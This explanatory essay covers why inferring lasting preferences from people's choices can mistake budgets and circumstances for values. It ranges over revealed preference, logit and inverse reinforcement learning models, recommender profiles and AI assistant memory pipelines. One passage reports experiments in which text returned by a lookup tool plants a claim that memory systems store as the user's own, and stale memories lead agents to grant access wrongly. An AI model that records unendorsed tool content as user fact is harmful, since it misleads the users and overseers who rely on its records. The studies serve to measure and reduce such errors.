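# Inferring lasting preferences from people's choices, and mistaking their circumstances for their values

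## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

Inferring a preference from a choice means working backwards from what a person did to what she wanted. Economists built a formal theory of this inference in the 1930s. Recommender systems, which select the products, films or posts a user sees, now make this inference automatically from clicks and purchases, and AI assistants make it from conversations and the tasks people give them. The inference can go wrong because people choose only among the options available to them, so their choices depend on money, time and luck as well as taste.

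Suppose a traveller has booked flights ten times, each time choosing a cramped $120 seat with a long stopover over a direct $260 flight with more legroom. She may value thrift, in which case she would choose the cheaper flight however much money she had. Or she may like comfort a lot but be unable to pay more than $150. Both explanations fit all ten bookings, and both would fit an eleventh booking of the cheaper flight at the same prices.

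Then she starts a job where her employer pays for any flight up to $400. If she is thrifty, she keeps booking the $120 seat because she considers the extra $140 a waste no matter who pays. If she booked cheap seats because she was short of money, she books the direct flight on her first business trip. An assistant that has stored "prefers cheap flights" will serve her well in the first case and badly in the second, and the ten bookings don't show which case applies.

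The example works only if thrift means a dislike of waste in general. Someone who simply prefers to keep her own $140 for other things would also switch once her employer pays. So the new job helps distinguish thrift from a lack of money, but it can't distinguish a lack of money from every other reason for holding on to one's own cash.

### Preferences, values and constraints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It belongs to a particular person and ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" or "desired" can apply to a thing on its own. For the traveller, it helps to use *preference* more strictly, to mean her ranking of options by what she wants, apart from what she can afford or reach. By that definition, the comfort-loving traveller preferred the direct flight even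 on the ten occasions when she booked the other one.

A *value* is a broader and more lasting concern than a preference, and it gives rise to many preferences. A thrifty person, for example, is thrifty about hotels and groceries too. A *motive* is someone's reason for acting on one occasion. The traveller with $150 had a motive for each booking, such as wanting to see her sister, but she wasn't seeking a low price for its own sake.

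A *constraint* is anything outside a person's wants that limits her options, such as money, time, health or availability. Her *choice set* is the set of options she could actually have chosen at the time, given her constraints. It can be much smaller than the set of options she was shown. For example, a booking site may display forty flights to a person who can afford only the cheapest. If an observer concludes from her booking that she loves bargains, that is *misattribution*, which means explaining a choice by the wrong cause.

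Preferences also differ in how long they last and how many situations they cover. A *stable preference* persists over time and across the situations to which it applies, like a liking for aisle seats on every flight. A *situational preference* holds only in a particular setting or for a particular purpose, like wanting the earliest departure on the day of a job interview. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Buying the wood is therefore poor evidence that she likes wood in general.

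It is easy to run situational preferences and constraints together, since both can lapse when circumstances change. But the traveller on her way to an interview really does want the early flight, while the traveller with $150 never wanted the cramped seat. Constraints can also last for decades. So a system that has learned to tell lasting patterns from passing ones has not thereby learned to tell wants from limits. (Whether preferences are themselves stable is a separate question, and a contested one.)

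Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Some economists hold that preferences only summarise what people choose and do not cause it. Their opponents, called mentalists, answer that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. They argue that which degree a student picks depends on what she thinks it will lead to, so the choice alone does not show how she ranks the outcomes. They also argue that people have preferences about things nobody can choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

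This dispute matters less in the traveller's case than one might expect. Even someone who identifies her preference with a pattern of choices has to say which choices belong to the pattern, and what she would book with $400 to spend is surely among them. A thrifty traveller and a comfort-loving one would book differently with $400 but could make the same ten choices with $150, so neither side can infer her preference from those ten choices alone.

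### Revealed preference keeps the budget in view

Economists began inferring preferences from choices because they wanted a theory they could test. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Paul Samuelson recalled that until the mid-1930s utility theory was close to a tautology: people act to maximise their satisfaction, and whatever they did must have maximised it, or they would have done something else. He assumed that a consumer spends a limited income as well as she can, and looked for hypotheses that observed prices and quantities could refute. In 1938 he proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but they kept the method, which is called *revealed preference*.

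Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the definition in its modern form. Suppose a consumer buys a bundle x, a list of quantities of each good, at prices p. Multiply each quantity by its price, add up, and the result is the cost of the bundle, written p·x. Then x is revealed preferred to another bundle y only if

p·x ≥ p·y

that is, only if y cost no more than x at the moment when she bought x. She could have had y, and she took x. If y cost more than she was spending, the purchase leaves the ranking of x and y open.

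Suppose a shopper has $40 a week to spend on pasta and fruit. Pasta costs $2 a packet in both weeks, but the price of a box of fruit falls from $5 in the first week to $2.50 in the second.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x: 10 pasta, 4 fruit | $40 | $30 |
| y: 5 pasta, 6 fruit | $40 | $25 |
| z: 10 pasta, 8 fruit | $60 | $40 |

In week 1 she buys x. Since y also cost $40, she has revealed a preference for x over y, but her choice shows nothing about z, which she could not afford. In week 2 she buys z although x would have cost her only $30, so she has revealed a preference for z over x. Both choices fit one unchanging ranking, with z above x and x above y. An observer who saw only the baskets would see that she bought twice as much fruit in week 2, and might well conclude that she had come to like fruit more.

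The traveller does not spend all her money on the ticket, so her bundle has to include the money she keeps. If she has $500 and books the $120 seat, she keeps $380. She could have booked the $260 direct flight and kept $240, so she has revealed a preference for the cheap seat and $380 over the direct flight and $240. If she has only $150, she cannot afford the direct flight, and booking the cheap seat reveals nothing about how much she values comfort. The booking and the fares are the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only those cannot tell whether she has revealed a preference without also knowing her budget.

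To apply Samuelson's definition, an economist must know what the buyer could afford before inferring a preference from a purchase. A system that logs only the purchase discards that information. Storing the fares on display as well would help somewhat, but it would not recover the buyer's $150 budget.

Real budgets are rarely strict limits. The traveller might have been able to find $260 by going without groceries for a week. If so, the definition does apply, and it correctly implies that she prefers a cheap flight with food to a comfortable flight without food. This is a preference between whole bundles, so it is not evidence that she likes cramped seats. Her *willingness to pay*, the most she would give for something, also differs from the most she is able to give.

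Under the theory's consistency axioms, a person may not reveal a preference for x over y in one purchase and for y over x in another. The most widely used version, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), also rules out longer chains of revealed preferences that lead back to their start, if at least one link is strict. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that if a set of purchases passes GARP, some well-behaved utility function (a numerical score for bundles that rises as the quantities rise) makes every purchase the highest-scoring bundle the consumer could afford.

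Passing the test doesn't show much. The thrifty traveller and the one with $150 both pass, since each chooses what she considers best from what she can afford. The test also relies heavily on the requirement that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction, any set of purchases is compatible with a consumer who is indifferent between everything.

### The logit model adds noise

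Revealed preference in this form treats every purchase as the best one available. People are less regular than that, and the same traveller facing the same fares may book differently on a Tuesday. The usual way to allow for this is the *logit choice model*, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973. It gives the probability that a person chooses option i:

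P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ exp(βu_j)

Here u_i is the utility of option i, a number for how much the person wants it. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive and turns differences in utility into ratios of probabilities. Dividing by the sum over every option j in the choice set makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks what she wants more.

If one of two options is better by 2 units of utility and β = 1, she picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88% of the time. That probability is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.5, and above 99% at β = 3. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility gap, so a gap of 1 with β = 2 also gives 88%. A strong preference followed carelessly can therefore produce the same choice probabilities as a mild one followed carefully.

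The same formula is used in machine learning, where researchers call such a chooser Boltzmann-rational and the formula itself the softmax. It is standard in *reward inference*, which means working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The main family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route choice is relatively easy to study this way because a map already shows most of the roads a driver could have taken, whereas there is no comparable map of what a shopper could have afforded.

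The two fields explain the noise differently. Economists assume that the person always chooses what is best for her at that moment, and that her choices look random only because the analyst doesn't know everything that affects them (her back hurts that day, or a friend is on the other flight). If these hidden influences have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logit formula follows exactly, and β is the inverse of their spread. The usual derivation in inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that the agent prefers randomising for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find that odd as an account of people, who presumably care about what they get rather than how unpredictable their choices are.

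On the economists' reading, a budget cannot be treated as noise, because the hidden influences are supposed to vary from one choice to the next, sometimes favouring the direct flight and sometimes the cheap one. A $150 limit is the same on all ten occasions and always works against the direct flight, so averaging over more bookings will not remove its effect.

The budget limit belongs in the choice set, which determines the options summed in the denominator. If the traveller can afford only the $120 flight, the sum has one term, equal to the numerator, so she books that flight with probability 1 whatever her utilities are. Ten such bookings carry no information about how much she likes comfort. Suppose the more comfortable direct flight has a utility 2 units higher for her, and β = 1. Once her employer pays, both flights enter the sum and she books the direct one 88% of the time. A thrifty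 traveller, for whom the $120 flight has a utility 2 units higher, books the direct one 12% of the time.

Whether researchers specify the choice set correctly depends partly on professional habit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an economist's model as consisting of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, and a reinforcement learning researcher's model as consisting of a reward function and a rule for how one state follows another. Reinforcement learning researchers can still include constraints by limiting the set of feasible actions, but they have to think to do so because constraints aren't a separate part of their model.

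Economists do this because they often want to predict what people will do when their options change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little over the years to give much basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under others. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. This method depends on distinguishing what Danes want in a car from what a car costs them. The traveller's new job likewise changes her options, but an assistant that has only her ten bookings has no separate estimate of her preferences.

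## How do recommenders and AI assistants turn repeated behaviour into a lasting profile?

A *profile* is the stored description of a user on which a system bases its output. Recommenders usually store numbers computed from clicks and purchases. AI assistants with a memory mostly store sentences that a language model writes after reading the user's conversations. Either kind of profile can omit the reason for the traveller's ten cheap bookings, so that reason can be lost before the system makes its first suggestion.

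### From purchases to a user vector

A shop's records can be arranged as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where each cell holds the number of times that user bought that item. Most cells are zero. *Matrix factorisation* compresses this table by giving every user and item a short list of numbers, called a vector. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until multiplying a user's vector and an item's vector entry by entry, then adding up the results, roughly reproduces what the table shows for that pair. The user's vector is her profile, and combining it in the same way with the vector of an item she has never bought gives a guess at how much she would like it.

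Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) reported in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that matrix factorization had outperformed older methods in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. But people rate very little of what they buy or watch. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) adapted the method to *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour, such as purchases and viewing habits, that a system records without asking for an opinion. They noted that such data contains no direct statement of what users prefer and very little evidence of what they dislike.

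Their solution was to split each count into a guess and a degree of confidence in the guess. Let r be the number of times user u bought item i. The guess p is 1 if she ever bought it and 0 if she never did. The confidence weight is

c = 1 + αr

where α sets how fast confidence grows with repetition. The algorithm then looks for user vectors x and item vectors y that minimise

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

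The first sum runs over every user-item pair. It penalises predictions that differ from the guess, more heavily where confidence is high. The second part keeps the numbers in the vectors small, so that the system does not draw strong conclusions from little data.

A simplified case with one number per vector shows the effect of repetition. The cheap flight's number is fixed at +1 and the direct flight's at −1, and α and λ are both 1. If the traveller has booked the cheap flight r times and never booked the direct one, her number x minimises (1 + r)(1 − x)² + x² + x², which gives x = (1 + r)/(3 + r).

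| Cheap flights booked | Confidence weight | Her number x | Score for cheap flight | Score for direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 |

This calculation doesn't include the traveller's budget. The thrifty traveller and the one with $150 both end up at 0.85, and each cheap booking lowers the direct flight's score for both of them. In the logit model, ten bookings by someone who could afford nothing else carry no information about how much she likes comfort, but here they raise the weight from 1 to 11.

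The direct flight gets p = 0 and a weight of 1 because she never booked it. It would get the same values if she had looked at it and turned it down, if she could not afford it, or if the site had never displayed it (which causes its own bias).

Someone who has booked the cheap seat ten times will very probably book it again while her income stays the same, and the tenth booking makes that prediction safer. The mistake is to treat confidence about her behaviour as confidence about her taste. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, make this step explicit in a deliberately simplified model, where they equate the match between a user's vector and an item's vector with her utility and assume that her preferences never change. They add that real vectors are uncertain and shift over time, and they separate uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty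 that it couldn't. Asking the traveller about her budget would remove some of the uncertainty about her taste, but another hundred bookings at the same income would not.

### Newer recommenders can revise a profile sooner

A sequential recommender uses a user's past actions, in order, to predict the next one. It can recompute the user's vector before each prediction, so last week's purchases can count for more than last year's. When the traveller's employer starts paying, a few direct bookings may be enough to change her profile. A wrong profile therefore doesn't last as long, but until her income changes, her recent bookings look just like the old ones.

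Recommenders built on language models can take a person's history as text, or take a written summary of it. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles made up of free-form descriptions of a person, which developers insert into the model's prompt. Unlike a score such as 0.85, a written profile can include the reason for a behaviour, such as "books cheap flights because she can't spend more than $150". Whether it does depends on the person or system that writes the summary.

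Some researchers have tried to build models that separate lasting wants from passing ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, argue that existing personalised reward models, which score possible answers by how well they would suit a given user, mix a person's stable traits with the circumstances of each episode. Their method maps each answer a person chose over others to one of a limited set of shared "persona" codes, and only then combines the codes with the current situation. For instance, someone deciding at work and someone shopping online may both pick short replies, and both would get the same code for liking efficiency. They report that this predicts choices better than earlier methods, especially when the situation changes. But a person who was short of money in every recorded episode would presumably get a code for thrift, because her record includes no choices she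 made when she had more money.

### From a remark to a stored sentence

People give reasons to assistants more often than to shops, because they explain themselves when they ask for things. Suppose a user asks for a hotel and adds, "something cheap this time, rent is due." She has said what she wants, that she wants it on this occasion, and why. The assistant can use all of this during the conversation, but a four-step process determines what is kept afterwards.

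The first is *extraction*, in which a language model reads the conversation under instructions to write down what will be useful later. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), the standard instructions are to record "durable facts" as "short standalone statements". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the instructions of several widely used memory tools to a common format, and some of their wording could keep a remark about rent from being stored in full. One set excludes one-off procedural details and transient results. Another, based on the tool Letta, advises against relative time words because their meaning will change. All of them require the model to label each memory as a fact, a preference, an intention, a rule or "other".

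A model that follows such instructions closely could drop "rent is due", the reason for the choice, as transient and "this time" as a relative time phrase. It would be left with "The user prefers cheap hotels", labelled as a preference because the list has no label for a constraint.

Each instruction makes sense by itself. An assistant has little reason to mention in October that rent was due in March. But the user wanted a cheap hotel in the same week the rent was due, so the same reasoning applies to forgetting that wish, and the harm comes from remembering it without the rent. The instructions based on another tool, LangMem, call for keeping supporting context when a reader would need it to interpret the memory, so a model that followed them might well keep the rent too.

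In the next step, *consolidation*, the system compares new statements with old ones and merges those that overlap. Suppose the same user asks for an inexpensive restaurant four weeks later, again just before payday. The two entries may become "The user prefers cheap options". The merged entry covers far more than hotels, and it no longer shows that both requests came in the last week of a month, which was the best clue that the user was short of money rather than expressing a taste. As in the recommender, repeated behaviour strengthens the profile, whatever its cause.

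In the third step, *retrieval*, the system turns a new request into a vector and fetches the stored sentences whose vectors are closest to it. Kwon tested whether uncertainty gets lost in this step. He compared several sentences with the plain statement that someone named Alice had administrator clearance, using a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A version with "probably" scored 0.91, a confident paraphrase 0.90, and an outright denial 0.78. So this kind of search barely distinguishes a hedged memory from a confident one. The vectors did still contain the difference, because a simple classifier could separate hedged sentences from confident ones without error. If the extraction step keeps a qualification, retrieval returns it with the rest of the sentence.

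The last step is *insertion*, in which the system pastes the retrieved sentences into the prompt next to the new request. When a user asks for a hotel for her parents' anniversary, the prompt now includes "The user prefers cheap options", without mentioning her rent or the date. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stored preference can also silently fix a tool's default settings, which can be harder to notice than a slanted answer. The hotel search might run with a low price cap that the user never chose. She then picks from a list of cheap hotels, and her pick can go back into the profile. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as the normal way personalised agents refine what they store.

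Ding and colleagues also note that an old memory can override new evidence because nothing marks it as expired. They classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or repairing it.

### How often qualifications disappear

The closest experimental parallel to the rent remark is Kwon's test of statements that were once true. He wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an administrator, then the talk moves to unrelated things. She has been demoted by the time an AI agent decides on her access requests. He fed each conversation to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. When the conversation included the demotion, both products updated their record and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the demotion happened outside the conversation, both still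 stored her administrator role as a plain fact in all four conversations, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

Kwon used only four conversations per condition and built them to show the effect, so we can't tell from them how common it is. Still, the condition without a correction is the usual case for remarks about money, because people who tell an assistant that rent is due seldom come back to say they can afford things again.

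Kwon tested expressions of doubt most cleanly with Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network and reconciles new ones with old. He gave it statements about twelve people. Zep never turned a claim with "probably" into an unqualified fact. But it dropped "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases, recording only that the person had been promoted, and it left out who had made the claim in all 12. Zep does keep the original sentence alongside the new fact.

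Kwon also reports that mem0, run with four different language models, turned casual remarks into confident records in at least four cases out of five. That figure needs more caution, because the five remarks were informal but expressed no doubt, along the lines of "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". Mem0 therefore had hardly any uncertainty to leave out.

The wording of the record matters because models act on it. When Kwon put the false statement about Alice directly into the prompt, all five models he tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. When he added "probably", two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. Among the further models he tried, the strongest, GPT-5.4, discounted even most hearsay. Better models may therefore make good use of qualifications, if the extraction step keeps them.

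Zhan and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a related problem, losing track of who said something. They planted seven kinds of claim in each of 50 customer-service conversations, which gave 350 pairs of versions. In one version, the user states the claim herself. In the other, it comes from elsewhere, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant, and she never endorses it. For example, an airline customer asks about cancellation rules, and the lookup tool returns text that mentions a report that her home city is Asterhaven. One model recorded that "The user's home city is Asterhaven".

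Zhan and colleagues crossed seven sets of extraction instructions with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims the user had not endorsed were stored as the user's own; the remaining combination stored none of these claims at all. On average, the models left out 74% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their source, and stored 17.8% as though the user had stated or decided them. About two thirds of the unendorsed claims that were stored were therefore wrongly attributed to the user. A language model classified the results, but when the researchers had two other models recheck several thousand doubtful cases, the overall rate of wrong attribution moved only from 17.8% to 18.0%.

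The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim:

| Unendorsed claim in the conversation | Stored in any form | Stored as the user's own |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party report about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% (as a fact about her) |
| Procedure from an outside source | 40.0% | 34.2% (as her standing rule) |
| Suggestion by the assistant | 27.4% | 13.0% (as her decision) |
| Suggestion from an outside source | 15.8% | 3.3% (as her preference) |

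So the models seldom mistook someone else's suggestion for the user's taste. That is reassuring about one source of false preferences, but the rent remark is a different case. The user said "something cheap" herself, and in this experiment a user's own words count as fully authorised, whatever prompted them.

### Instructions that preserve the qualification

Both papers tried instructing the extracting model to keep what it would otherwise strip out. Kwon told the model to preserve any hedge, attribution or sign of informality, and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". For hearsay about Alice, the agent's wrongful grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of requests it passed to someone else to decide rose from 35% to 70%. The claim itself still reached memory in all five trials. Some hedges were still lost, but statements that were confident to begin with stayed confident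 and the agent acted on them without error, so the instruction did not simply make every memory vague.

Zhan and colleagues first forced the models to store the planted claims, which raised the share recorded as the user's own to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve who made each claim, how uncertain it was and whether the user endorsed it, the share fell to 9.9%, though the models stored about as many claims as before. The benefit varied widely between models. With the added instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro still made this error in 0.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 29.7%.

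A similar instruction would probably help keep reasons too, but neither paper tested that. The woman with rent to pay was quite sure she wanted a cheap hotel, and she wasn't hedging or repeating hearsay. Kwon's wording lists "last week" among the markers to keep, so it might also keep "this time", and a model reading "wanted a cheap hotel this time" would have a hint that the wish was temporary. To keep "rent is due", the instruction would have to mention reasons as well.

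### What users can see and correct

A person who knows what an assistant has stored about her could supply the missing reason herself. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* distinguishes two kinds of ChatGPT memory. Saved memories are explicit entries. *Reference chat history* is a setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally, and what it derives from them can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, even if the user deletes the conversations they came from. Deleting the chat about the hotel could therefore remove the only mention of the rent and leave "prefers cheap options" in place.

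OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, an early announcement of the feature, describes memories as not "linked to specific conversations". One of its examples is a kindergarten teacher who has 25 students and prefers 50-minute lessons. The stored sentence would read the same whether she likes lessons of that length or her school's timetable requires them.

The controls have expanded since then. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), an independent guide that cites OpenAI's help pages as of late September, lists a memory summary that users can read and correct, and sources shown under personalised replies. Some of these controls may be missing on some plans or in some regions. The sources could help a user trace a strange suggestion back to the conversation behind it. The guide also notes that, according to OpenAI, the summary may not include everything ChatGPT can draw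 on. A user could therefore find nothing wrong in the summary and still get suggestions for cheap hotels because of something it leaves out.

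## Why can the same choices fit several different motives?

Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how she goes about getting it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Even if an assistant kept everything that profiles tend to lose, including the fares on display and a traveller's bank balance, and could predict without error what she would book in any situation, it could not tell what she wants without assuming something about how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

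### Behaviour combines a planner with a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann call what someone wants her *reward*, R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. They call the way she decides her *planner*, p. It covers her skill at getting what she wants and also her failings, such as forgetfulness or a habit of taking the first flight on the list. A *policy*, π, is a complete description of what she would do in every situation. The planner turns the reward into the policy:

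p(R) = π

The observer knows the behaviour π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward R, which is like naming two numbers when told only that their product is 12. The paper's first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

A tight budget is a separate difficulty. In this framework it belongs to the environment, which determines what actions are possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly. Without knowing the traveller's budget, an observer can't tell whether her ten cheap bookings reflect thrift or a lack of money, even if the traveller decides flawlessly. Even an observer who knows the budget can't tell what she wants without assuming something about how she decides.

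Watching a traveler for longer can help reveal that her budget limited her choices, but not how she turns her preferences into choices. When she switches to a direct flight after her employer starts paying, we can infer that she wanted comfort all along only if we assume that she tends to book what she wants.

### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy, and they call these pairs degenerate. The comfort-loving traveller books the $120 seat while she has $150 and the direct flight once her employer pays. The table compares the three pairs' explanations of her choices with the one most people would give.

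| Explanation | How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Takes the most comfortable flight she can afford, with some mistakes | Comfort |
| Perfect optimiser | Always does what she wants most | To make exactly the bookings she makes, for their own sake |
| Indifferent agent | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Agent that does the opposite | Always does what she wants least | To avoid exactly the bookings she makes |

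All four rows predict the same bookings at every price and every income, so no further booking can rule any of them out. But an assistant would act very differently for her depending on which row it assumed. If it assumed she was a perfect optimiser, it would copy her bookings, including her mistakes. If it assumed she was indifferent, it would have no reason to book one flight over another. If it assumed she does the opposite of what she wants, it would book the flights she never chooses.

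Opposite motives can produce the same action in ordinary life. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other here, and both lead her to call.

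Looking inside Alice's head might settle whether she was going by the cards or by Bob's manner, provided one could tell which thoughts were about the cards and which were about his manner. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help in practice. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who draws conclusions from those other games is already making large assumptions about how people work.

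### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A standard way to make the rule precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

If a planner and a reward fit the traveller's behaviour, a short extra program can apply the planner to the reward and produce her policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. The indifferent agent, for example, is just the policy with a few lines added to make it ignore the reward. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't fix the rule, since the indifferent agent takes about as long to run as the policy.

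Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the reverse of a sensible one. If we flip the sign of the traveller's reward and also make her planner work against whatever reward it is given, the two changes cancel out and the predicted choices stay the same. She now hates comfort and reliably acts against her own wishes, but this account is barely longer than the ordinary one.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, with arguments but no proof, that the ordinary explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour a wrong answer. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number she has just seen changes what she will pay, and why this effect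 seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and a record of behaviour can't settle that either. The claim is plausible, but the mirror-image result would hold even if it were false.

### Some assumptions are better than others

The argument shows that we can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone. It doesn't show that all assumptions are equally good, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim it does. They note that people routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

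One of the paper's more alarming results is that if an assistant knows nothing about a person's reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. But this result covers every conceivable reward, including that of a traveller who wants to miss her flights. It is much less worrying for an assistant that can reasonably treat such rewards as very unlikely.

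The logit model is the usual choice, and it fixes the planner in advance by assuming that people are more likely to choose an option the more they want it. This excludes the indifferent agent and the agent that does the opposite of what it wants. Excluding the perfect optimiser also requires an assumption about the reward, such as that travellers care about legroom and price rather than about making particular bookings for their own sake.

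When every motive would lead to the same action, seeing that action doesn't reveal the person's motive, even to an observer with a correct model of how the person chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a robot helping someone build one of two block structures. Both start with the same block, so seeing the person place it doesn't help the robot learn which structure they want, however rational it assumes they are. Similarly, if someone can afford only one of the flights on offer, seeing them book it ten times doesn't show what they prefer in a flight.

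Other results rely on weaker assumptions about the person. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) covers yes-or-no decisions that people make without knowing the outcome, where their preference is how they trade off two kinds of mistake. Someone deciding whether to leave early for the airport, for example, weighs a wasted hour against a missed flight. If the road is always clear, nearly everyone leaves late and an observer learns little, but if traffic is unpredictable, people who weigh the two mistakes differently will leave at different times. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can sometimes recover them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

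In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study a case where the observer doesn't know which options the chooser considered. An AI adviser recommends an option from a menu that it may misread. They assume that when the menu grows, the adviser still considers every option it considered before. Suppose it picks y from one menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first. It must have considered y both times, so it ranks x above y. This rule can leave other pairs of options unranked. The whole ranking can be identified under a stricter assumption. Whenever one menu, as the adviser reads it, lies inside another, the real menus must be nested in the same way.

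The ranking they recover is the adviser's, not the user's, but the same reasoning works for the traveller. Suppose her employer pays for all her flights and raises its limit from $150 to $400. If she books the cheap seat under the old limit and the direct flight under the new one, she prefers the direct flight, because she considered the cheap seat both times. If she books the cheap seat both times, the rule can't determine which she prefers, since she may have overlooked the direct flight. The rule also assumes that she picks the best of the options she considers, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies.

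### What happens when the assumption is slightly wrong

No model of human decision-making is exactly right, so it matters how much error in the model the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the models that researchers most often assume. An algorithm that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption.

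The logit model does better. It can identify what would be best for a person as long as she takes every possible action at least sometimes and the best one most often, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. But if the aim is to rank all the courses of action open to her, the model can be wrong only about the value of β, which measures how reliably she picks what she wants more.

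The assumption that people choose the best action more often than any other fails when their biases are strong and systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

Skalse and Abate's more worrying results concern two other parts of the model: what the person's actions lead to and how much she discounts the future. A tiny error in either can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Even when the model is right, there is no guarantee that a reward learned under one set of circumstances will still work if those circumstances change slightly.

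Suppose a traveller chooses between a train, worth 4 to her, and a flight that is on time 90% of the time. She takes the flight 73% of the time, so under a logit model with β = 1, its average worth to her is 5. She may not care about delays and value the flight at 5 whether or not it is late, or she may value an on-time flight at 15 and a late one at −85, since 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85 is also 5. Both explanations predict the same choices at 90% punctuality, so no number of bookings at that rate can distinguish them. If punctuality falls to 85%, a traveller who doesn't care about delays will still fly 73% of the time, but one who does will fly only 2% of the time, because the flight's average worth to her falls to 0.

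*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) helps explain why researchers could often ignore this ambiguity. In many applications, every reward that fits the data leads to the same results as the true one, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds. Problems appeared when researchers used a learned reward in a new environment. For the traveller, a new job or a new airline would be a new environment.

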